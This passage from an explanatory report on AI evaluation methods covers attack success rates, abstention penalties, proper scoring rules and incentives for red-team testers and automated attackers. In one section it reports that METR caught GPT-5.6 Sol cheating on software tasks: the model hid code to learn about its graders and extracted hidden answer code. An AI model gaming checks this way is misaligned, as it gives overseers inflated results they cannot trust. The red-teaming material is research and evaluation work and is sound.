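where $c$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and type of attack. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of goals not yet achieved.

The average falls more slowly because some goals have a tiny chance of success per attempt. The easy goals fall early, and the ones that remain are increasingly the hard ones. A simple case is a set of goals whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share unachieved after $K$ attempts is then

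$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

The table compares this with a set in which every goal has the same chance.

| Attempts per goal | Unachieved if every $p = 0.5$ | Unachieved if $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Practically 0% | 1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent $b$ appears when the density of goals near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and that under mild assumptions it appears only then. The more goals have almost no chance of success, the smaller $b$ is. With $b = 0.3$, making ten times as many attempts only halves the share of goals not yet achieved. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Every prompt succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard goals to slow the rise in the average success rate.

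An ASR at one value of $K$ can therefore be a poor guide to the ASR at another. Suppose every attack goal has a 2% chance of success against one system. Against a second system, a tenth of the goals have a 50% chance and the rest have none. With one attempt per goal, the first system looks safer because its ASR is 2%, compared with 5% for the second. With 100 attempts per goal, the first system's ASR rises to 87% and the second's to only 10%. Evaluators can reveal such a reversal by reporting the ASR at several values of $K$.

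### Matching attempts and reporting the result

Real attackers can keep trying, so a best-of-$K$ rate is a legitimate measure of the danger. Two such rates are comparable in this respect if they use the same $K$. The evaluator should choose $K$ to suit the threat model. If a provider suspends accounts after about 20 suspicious requests, the best of 20 is a reasonable measure for an attacker with one account, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can try thousands of times.

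Two attacks may use the same number of attempts but require different amounts of effort. One attempt might be a plain request, and another might follow 500 rounds of optimization, so the evaluator should also report the compute and access each attack needed. Extra attempts also help less when someone wants working instructions but can't tell which of 50 answers is correct.

The label on a rate doesn't always reveal how the evaluator calculated it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some studies use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeded, while another uses it for the ASR of the single best attack template across all goals. If two templates each succeed on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. A report on the bank's chatbot could avoid such confusion by stating the following:

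| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Success criteria | The reply contains a true detail of another customer's account |
| Goals and their source | 100 goals written from the test specification, each checked against the bank's policy |
| System tested | Model version, instructions, temperature and active safeguards |
| Conditions of attack | Text messages only, with no access to the model's internals |
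| How testers developed the attack | On a different model and 50 other goals |
| Attempts and how they combine | 20 conversations per goal, where one success is enough; single-attempt rate also given |
| Judge errors | TPR and FPR for each system and attack, with the number of human labels |
| Uncertainty | An interval that covers both the sample of goals and the judge's errors |

Evaluators should also keep every response and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs they had from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. With 50 logged responses per goal, another evaluator can calculate the ASR for any smaller number of attempts or score the same responses with a better judge.

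## How do scoring rules change what a benchmark rewards?

Even if a judge labels every response correctly, the evaluator still has to decide how many points each kind of response earns. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, in which the system declines to answer because it is unsure. If a system's best guess at a historical date has a 25% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than an abstention, so this grading never rewards a system for admitting that it doesn't know.

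On multiple-choice tests, guessing raises a system's expected score even when it knows nothing about the subject. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that a random guess on MMLU's four-option questions earns 0.25 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which such a reply may score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

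### Penalties for wrong answers

An evaluator can discourage guessing by subtracting $k$ points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is more than zero when $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, the evaluator sets that fraction equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

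| Confidence threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average points from a 50% guess | Average points from an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

At $t = 0.75$, for example, a 50% guess earns $0.5 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$. (Kalai and colleagues' preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which looks like a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.)

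Other versions of the rule use different points but favour the same decisions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, multiply all the points by $1-t$. At $t = 0.85$, a right answer then earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention earns nothing. On their scale, a system's average score is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy} - t)$$

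where coverage is the share of questions the system answers and accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A system therefore beats one that abstains on everything only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above $t$.

### Two models under three penalties

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show those results rescored.

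| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, leads by two percentage points on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 1, answering beats abstaining only if more than 50% of the answers are right. The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it answered, and o4-mini on 24%.

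Rescoring compares answers the models gave on a test that didn't announce these penalties. The models might have answered differently if the instructions had mentioned them.

### The case for stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that scoring helps explain why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Some errors originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text, but facts such as strangers' birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but developers also want high scores on benchmarks that reward guessing.

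This argument about incentives is strong and applies to any system, including one that can search the web. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks caused today's models to guess as much as they do. Ravikumar cites a study by Kirichenko and others in which training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. That fits the argument, but the average covers only two pairs of models.

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold and the corresponding penalty for a wrong answer. Some national exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, and candidates are told so in advance. The researchers also want the penalties added to mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while most leaderboards still reward guessing.

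They developed the proposal in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes accompanying its code, they gave four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining. The paper's version of the rule gives 1 point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and $t$ points for an abstention. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the models abstained more often as $t$ rose. But when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored lower than a system that abstained on everything, because too many of their answers were wrong.

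### Scoring stated probabilities

A single threshold reveals little about how well a system estimates its chance of being right. At $t = 0.5$, a system should answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure. To test the whole range, an evaluator can ask the system for the probability that each answer is right and score that probability with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

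Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the loss is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.42 if it says 70% and only 0.30 if it says 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The Brier score fixes this by squaring the gap. If the system states a probability $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is $(q-y)^2$. For a system that is 70% sure and says so, the expected loss is

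$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

Under the Brier score, a system that believes its answer is 70% likely to be correct has an expected loss of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, 0.30 if it states 100%, and 0.25 if it states 50%. In general, a system with true belief $p$ and stated confidence $q$ has an expected loss of $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is lowest when $q = p$.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The same system has an expected loss of 0.61 at a stated confidence of 70%, 0.69 at 50% and 1.39 at 99%. Brier loss can't exceed 1, but log loss is infinite for a wrong answer stated with complete certainty.

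A system can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated because, as Terven and colleagues explain, the score also reflects how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two systems each get half their answers right. The first assigns every answer a probability of 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier loss is 0.25. The second assigns 80% to every right answer and 20% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, because its 80% answers are always right, but its loss is lower, at 0.04.

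These scores also don't measure how much a system knows. A system that gets every question wrong and gives each answer a zero probability of being correct has a perfect score under both rules, so evaluators should report accuracy too.

### From one threshold to all of them

Proper scoring rules can be built from threshold scores. Suppose many people use a system, each with a different threshold $t$, and each accepts an answer only if the system's stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. On Terven and colleagues' scale, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

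$$\int_0^s (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)^2 \quad \text{for a right answer,}$$

$$\int_0^s (-t)\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 \quad \text{for a wrong one.}$$

This equals the Brier loss multiplied by minus one half, plus half a point if the answer is right. A good Brier score therefore reflects sensible decisions across the whole range of thresholds, whereas a single abstention penalty tests decisions at only one threshold.

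*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over thresholds in the same way but uses the original penalty, $t/(1-t)$. Its Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) gives a right answer $s$ points and a wrong one $s + \ln(1-s)$. Because the penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, BAS penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Brier loss | Log loss | BAS |
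|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 | −5.91 |

BAS differs from log loss mainly in how it scores underconfidence. Log loss penalizes 1% confidence in a right answer as heavily as 99% confidence in a wrong one. Under BAS, the first earns 0.01 points and the second loses 3.62. A system that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence scores zero under BAS, the same as if it had abstained.

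Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SimpleQA, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19% and 20%) and nearly the same average gap between confidence and accuracy (68 and 69 points). But Llama scored −2.97 on BAS and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers came with near-total confidence. Log loss also penalizes such answers heavily, and it was highly correlated with BAS across the models and tests. An evaluator who already reports log loss may therefore learn little more from BAS until models become underconfident more often.

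The result also depended on how the researchers asked for a probability. When they asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, its score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Adjusting its original probabilities with a separate set of labelled questions raised the score to 0.02. That is barely better than abstaining on every question, because the adjustment reduced the model's overconfidence but didn't make more of its answers correct.

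*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate agents, warns that one wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the score. If a system gives a wrong answer with 100% confidence, its average score is minus infinity. Evaluators can avoid this by capping stated probabilities, but the result then depends on the cap. The same mistake loses 3.6 points with a cap of 99% and 5.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

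### Do models follow the stated rule?

A stated penalty can improve a model's decisions only if the model takes it into account. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained more as the penalty rose, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

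The researchers then ignored the models' decisions about whether to answer and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the average score of all ten models in the published results for penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated probabilities therefore contained useful information that the models hadn't acted on. But all ten scores were still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

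Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, adding a line to the prompt that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which makes no sense if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that the models were following the threshold.

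The models also barely used the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. They averaged 0.04 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Training one of the models to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 didn't solve the problem. It answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3, which wasn't used in training, than at 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

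Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold, though not reliably. The four models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon also discusses work by Kumaran and others, who found the same general pattern in large models, but with cut-offs in the wrong places. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer even if it was only 10% sure. Moon's own tests included no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so they may provide little evidence about today's strongest systems.

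Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers, but the filter still needs accurate probabilities. Terven and colleagues trained a separate model to decide which of another model's answers to release. They trained it on TriviaQA, and on new questions from that dataset it released 31% of answers, while a simpler confidence filter released 20%. The error rate among released answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. But on a different set of questions, it still scored lower than it would have by abstaining every time. Moon's filter had a similar weakness when he adjusted its probabilities on one dataset and used it on another.

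Evaluators also need a consistent definition of abstention. In Moon's tests without the "I abstain" line, a judge model counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those had no abstention in the first sentence. Ravikumar adds that evaluators need to count safety refusals separately. Otherwise, a model that refuses a virology question for safety reasons might get credit for recognizing the limits of its knowledge.

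### Choosing the threshold

Even if models followed stated penalties perfectly, someone would still have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose model A answers every question and is right 80% of the time, while model B answers half and is right on 95% of those.

| Threshold | Penalty | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
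| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | 0.25 |

The ranking of models A and B changes at a threshold of 0.65. The developer of a trivia app might prefer A while a hospital prefers B, and facts about the models can't determine which preference a public benchmark should adopt. Ravikumar mentions an index by Jackson and others that fixes the penalty at 1, and only three of 36 models scored above zero on it. A different penalty could have changed both that number and the ranking.

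Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which vary too much between uses for one benchmark to capture. They argue that the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the test states them, because a model that adjusts to each threshold could be the best at all of them. But many of the models Wang and Moon tested behaved more like A and B, hardly adjusting to the threshold, so the choice of threshold could still decide which of them ranks first.

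Averaging over thresholds still requires a judgement about how much weight to give each one. BAS gives a user who accepts answers at 10% confidence the same weight as one who requires 90%, although Wu and colleagues allow other weights for risky uses. An evaluator with a particular decision in mind can set the threshold by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a wrong drug dose does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. A general benchmark has no single use that determines the threshold, so its developers should publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then calculate a score with their own penalty for wrong answers.

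### Scoring an agent that cheats

With agents, evaluators also have to decide what to do when a system gets the right result by forbidden means. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

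METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

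| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits a customer who can't use work produced that way. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding the exploits took skill of another kind. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. It also assumes that the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar ones where it didn't.

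METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

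## What goes wrong when testers are rewarded for rare successes?

Scoring rules affect testers as well as the AI systems they test. Companies pay bounties for successful attacks, and competitions give prizes to whoever finds the most. Researchers can more easily publish an attack that works than one that fails, and developers train automated attackers to maximize a success score. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that incentives for human testers ranged from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

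Rewarding testers for making a model fail encourages them to look hard for failures, which is what a developer wants. But the reward also affects which prompts they try, when they stop and which results they report, so their success rate partly reflects how they were rewarded.

### A prize for two successes in ten attempts

A prize can change which prompt a tester chooses. Suppose a developer pays for any prompt that succeeds in at least 2 of 10 attempts. Prompt A uses a familiar method and succeeds 5% of the time. Prompt B uses an untested idea that has a 10% chance of working. If the idea works, B succeeds in 40% of attempts, and otherwise it never succeeds. B's average success rate is therefore 4%, lower than A's.

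The chance of at least two successes is one minus the chances of getting none and exactly one:

$$P_A = 1 - 0.95^{10} - 10(0.05)(0.95)^9 \approx 8.6\%$$

$$P_B = 0.1\,\left[1 - 0.6^{10} - 10(0.4)(0.6)^9\right] \approx 9.5\%$$

A tester who wants the prize should choose B. Other payment rules would lead to different choices.

| What the developer pays for | Prompt A | Prompt B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
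| Each success | 0.5 expected successes | 0.4 expected successes | A |
| At least 1 success in 10 | 40% chance of the prize | 9.9% | A |
| At least 2 successes in 10 | 8.6% | 9.5% | B |
| At least 3 successes in 10 | 1.2% | 8.3% | B |

Prompt A usually succeeds once or not at all, so the tester earns nothing when the threshold is two. Prompt B succeeds mostly in the few cases where its idea works, and in those cases it almost always reaches the threshold. The higher the threshold, the more a tester gains by gambling on an idea that will probably fail.

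A developer may want testers to gamble in this way, because an attack that works 40% of the time is worth knowing about. But the winning results can mislead anyone who reads them as success rates. Testers who win with A record an average success rate of 21%, more than four times the true rate, while those who win with B record 42%, close to the 40% rate of an attack that works. A developer who sees only "2 out of 10" can't tell whether the tester was mostly lucky or found a serious weakness.

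Retries without a penalty make lucky wins more common. If a tester can run A in ten separate batches of ten and submit only the best batch, the chance of winning rises from 8.6% to 59%.

### The winner's curse

The overestimate in A's winning results is an example of the winner's curse, which arises when someone picks the highest of many noisy results and reports it as measured. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 prompts, each with a true success rate of 1%, and tries each one 10 times. The expected number that succeed at least once is

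$$1000\,(1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 96$$

About four of the prompts will succeed at least twice, for a measured rate of 20% or more. Those four will look at least 20 times as effective as they are if the tester reports them. Even the average measured rate for all 96 is about 10%, because the tester has discarded the 904 prompts that never succeeded.

Fresh trials remove this illusion. If the tester runs each of the four prompts another 100 times, about 4 of the 400 new attempts should succeed, matching the true rate of 1%. The tester has to leave out the attempts used to select the prompts, because adding 10 fresh attempts to an original result of 2 out of 10 would still give an average success rate of about 10%.

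Selection is still a good way to find strong prompts. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts actually work 30% of the time. Choosing every prompt with at least two successes would then give about 13 prompts, including 8 or 9 of the strong ones. Retesting each of these with 20 fresh attempts would show which ones work, because a strong prompt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least twice and a weak one has less than a 2% chance.

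The same thing can happen with whole attack methods. Suppose 20 research teams each test a new method on 100 goals, and every method has a true success rate of 30%. If the random errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 39% on average. If only that team publishes, the reported success rate will be about 9 percentage points too high on average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this kind of overestimate in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score on a small set of items. The researchers compared those scores with results on 600 items held out from selection. The overestimate was about as large as their model of random noise implied.

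Fresh trials don't correct errors that recur every time. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied choices such as which city to send a refugee to. They found that evaluating a choice on separate data removes the winner's curse when the estimates are right on average, but may not when they are biased. In red-teaming, the bias can come from the judge. If a judge counts confused replies as successes, a search will favour prompts that produce confused replies, and those prompts will score just as well in fresh trials. This bias can be very large. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report an average success rate of 96.0% for one type of attack when they used keyword matching and 2.7% when they used a language model as the judge. The second round of trials therefore needs a better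 judge as well as new attempts.

### What higher bounties change

Google pays outside researchers who report security flaws in its products. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most critical systems from \$31,337 to \$101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months from July.

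The monthly total rose by about 13, or 37%. Flaws with exceptionally good reports tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Flaws in the most critical systems also became more common, while the share in a middle tier fell. About as many new participants joined each month as before, but a few were unusually productive. Experienced participants also found more of the valuable flaws than before.

There was no similar increase in two other Google programmes that hadn't raised their rewards, so the higher payments probably had some effect. The evidence is strongest for the most critical systems. The researchers found no clear jump in the total number of flaws after allowing for existing trends, and they couldn't rule out other causes.

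The study covered ordinary software flaws, but it is useful to anyone who counts successful attacks on AI systems. The count depends on how many people are looking, how skilled they are and what they expect to earn, so the 37% rise doesn't show that Google's software became 37% less secure. Similarly, if an AI developer doubles its bounty and then receives twice as many successful attacks, its model may be no weaker than before.

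Bounties also attract submissions that take little effort to produce. In 2025, people began using AI tools to write bug reports, and reviewers were sometimes overwhelmed by the number of poor ones. A programme that pays only for confirmed flaws avoids paying for these reports, but someone still has to read them.

### The UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge

In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Gray Swan ran a month-long competition with a prize pool of \$171,800. Participants attacked 22 anonymous models acting as agents, and pursued 44 attack goals, such as revealing confidential data or making a forbidden purchase. The organizers called a successful attack a break. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the payment rules:

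| Prize | Total | How to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | \$86,000 | Achieve the most breaks, with ties decided by speed |
| Shared pools | \$45,000 | Achieve any break that counts, for an equal share of a \$15,000 pool |
| First-break bounties | \$25,800 | Be the first to achieve every goal in a weekly wave against one model, for \$300 |
| Over-refusals | \$10,000 | Be among the top 20 finders of harmless requests that models refuse, for \$500 |
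| Newcomers | \$5,000 | Be among the first 50 new participants to achieve a break, for \$100 |

About 94% of the money was for breaks, and participants lost only time on failed attempts. The 10 people with the most breaks also won fast-tracked job interviews. Participants could count only one break for each combination of model and goal, so they had no reason to repeat a success. But someone who found a widely effective attack could count a break for every combination it worked on, while someone who found a rare weakness in a single model could count only one.

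*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper about the competition, found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five goals and two models. The payment rules would encourage this, but everyone competed under the same rules, so we can't tell whether different rules would have led to more varied attacks.

According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts and achieved about 62,000 breaks. Prizes went to 161 people, and the top ten on the leaderboard received 31% of the pool. The top five each had exactly 924 breaks, which equals 44 goals times 21 models. They had probably achieved almost every break available, so the leaderboard ranked them by speed.

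Breaks per chat ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. These rates partly depend on the payment rules. A participant who fails 29 times, succeeds on the next attempt and moves on to another goal has a success rate of 1 in 30, or about 3%. If the organizers had paid for every success, the participant might have repeated the working attack another 70 times, raising the rate to 71% even though the model was just as secure.

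OpenAI's o3 joined late in the competition, which according to the paper may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, because participants could begin with attacks that had already worked on other models. The rates are still some evidence about which models were harder to break, because the models' names were hidden and most of the models faced tens of thousands of chats under the same rules.

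The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and tried them on 19 models. One attempt per goal achieved 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model, and ten attempts achieved nearly all of them on most models. These figures are much higher than the rates in the competition because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded. Luck can't explain most of the original successes, though, because the attacks also worked in these new trials, including on two models that hadn't been in the competition.

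Small changes to prize rules can discourage hopeless attempts. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* run by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, failed attempts carry no penalty, but ties go to the participant with the higher success rate. A participant who expects a close finish then has a reason to submit only attacks likely to work. That makes the success rate look higher and leaves unusual ideas untested.

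### Automated attackers

Rewarding automated attackers for success during training can have an effect similar to paying human testers for it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) trained one language model to write questions that would make another give offensive replies. Without this training, 3.7% of the questions worked. With a reward for success, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker was repeating a pattern that worked. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), the attacker also produced a very narrow range of prompts when researchers removed the part of the reward that encouraged variety.

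Newer models and training methods haven't solved the problem. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defender that was also learning. The attacker wrote 16 prompts for each attack goal. Each prompt received 1 point if a judge model classified it as a success and 0 otherwise, and training made the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored above the group's average. A successful new kind of attack received no more points than a successful copy of an old one.

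Tava measured diversity by turning each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between prompts written for the same goal. In three runs, diversity fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of goals achieved on the first attempt against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in diversity.

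The mix of successful attacks also changed. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical question, but 63% of successes near the end of training did. The final share ranged from 32% to 79% across runs. If a developer had fixed the weakness to such requests after the run with the 79% share, the measured success rate would probably have dropped sharply, even if most other weaknesses remained.

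Part of the measured decline in diversity may come from prompts getting longer during training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the decline was 28% to 32%, with wide margins of error. This comparison used only 25 goals, and Tava decided when to stop the experiment after seeing interim results. The experiment also had no attacker trained with a different reward, so it can't show that rewarding success alone caused the decline. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up study, lists other possible causes, including the judge's scoring, the defender's adaptation and the diversity measure itself.

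One remedy is to reward variety as well as success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a language model to generate many different attack goals, then rewarded the attacker for prompts that differed from its earlier attempts. The attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods and still highly effective.

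Later results are mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a similar reward in two setups. In one, the attacker did slightly worse on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but its attacks were more varied and worked better on other kinds. In the other, which had given the best results without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

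The kind of variety the reward measures also matters, because an attacker can change its wording while using the same strategy every time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), whose method also produced a narrow range of attacks, describes a technique that kept the attacker's wording varied but left its main strategy unchanged. The paper suggests rewarding new strategies but doesn't test this.

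### Paying for forecasts

As a hypothetical alternative, a developer could pay testers for accurately predicting which prompts will succeed. Each tester would submit a prompt and estimate its probability of success. The developer would then run the prompt and score the estimate with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, so exaggerating the probability would lower the tester's expected pay.

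A proper scoring rule isn't enough if testers can choose their own prompts. An honest tester's expected Brier loss is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prompt's chance of success. The loss is 0.24 when $p = 0.4$ but shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A request for a pancake recipe won't make a model do anything forbidden, so a tester can submit it with a forecast of 0% and get a perfect score. Testers therefore have a reason to avoid the uncertain prompts from which the developer would learn most.

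One remedy is to fix the prompt set in advance and ask every tester to forecast its outcomes. The unavoidable loss, $p(1-p)$, is then the same for everyone, so a tester can do better only by forecasting more accurately. This works well for measurement, but testers no longer look for new attacks.

The other remedy lets testers choose their prompts but pays them only for improving on a reference forecast, such as one from a statistical model of past attacks. If the reference gives a probability $r$, the tester gives $q$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the payment is

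$$(r-y)^2 - (q-y)^2$$

The tester can't affect the first term by changing $q$, so honest reporting still earns the most on average. An honest tester who knows the true chance expects to earn $(r-p)^2$, which is zero if the reference was right. The table compares this payment with a reward of 1 for each success.

| Prompt | True chance | Reference forecast | Expected reward for success | Expected Brier loss | Expected pay for improvement |
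|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-known attack that still works | 98% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| New attack | 40% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Old attack that rarely works now | 5% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Rewarding success favours the well-known attack, the Brier score favours the recipe, and paying for improvement favours the two prompts that the reference got wrong. Paying for improvement also rewards a tester for showing that a feared attack no longer works, which a bounty for successes would not.

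This scheme depends on a good reference forecast. If the reference gives every prompt a 20% chance, a tester earns 0.04 for each harmless recipe and can submit thousands of them. The developer also has to update the reference after each discovery, or testers can keep earning money from the same discovery.

Another difficulty is that a tester who honestly gives the new attack a 40% chance loses 0.16 each time it fails. If the developer cancels these losses, the tester can expect 0.24 by being honest but 0.38 by claiming to be certain, so the rule is no longer proper. A fixed wage for a fixed number of forecasts could cover the losses without encouraging exaggeration or extra submissions.

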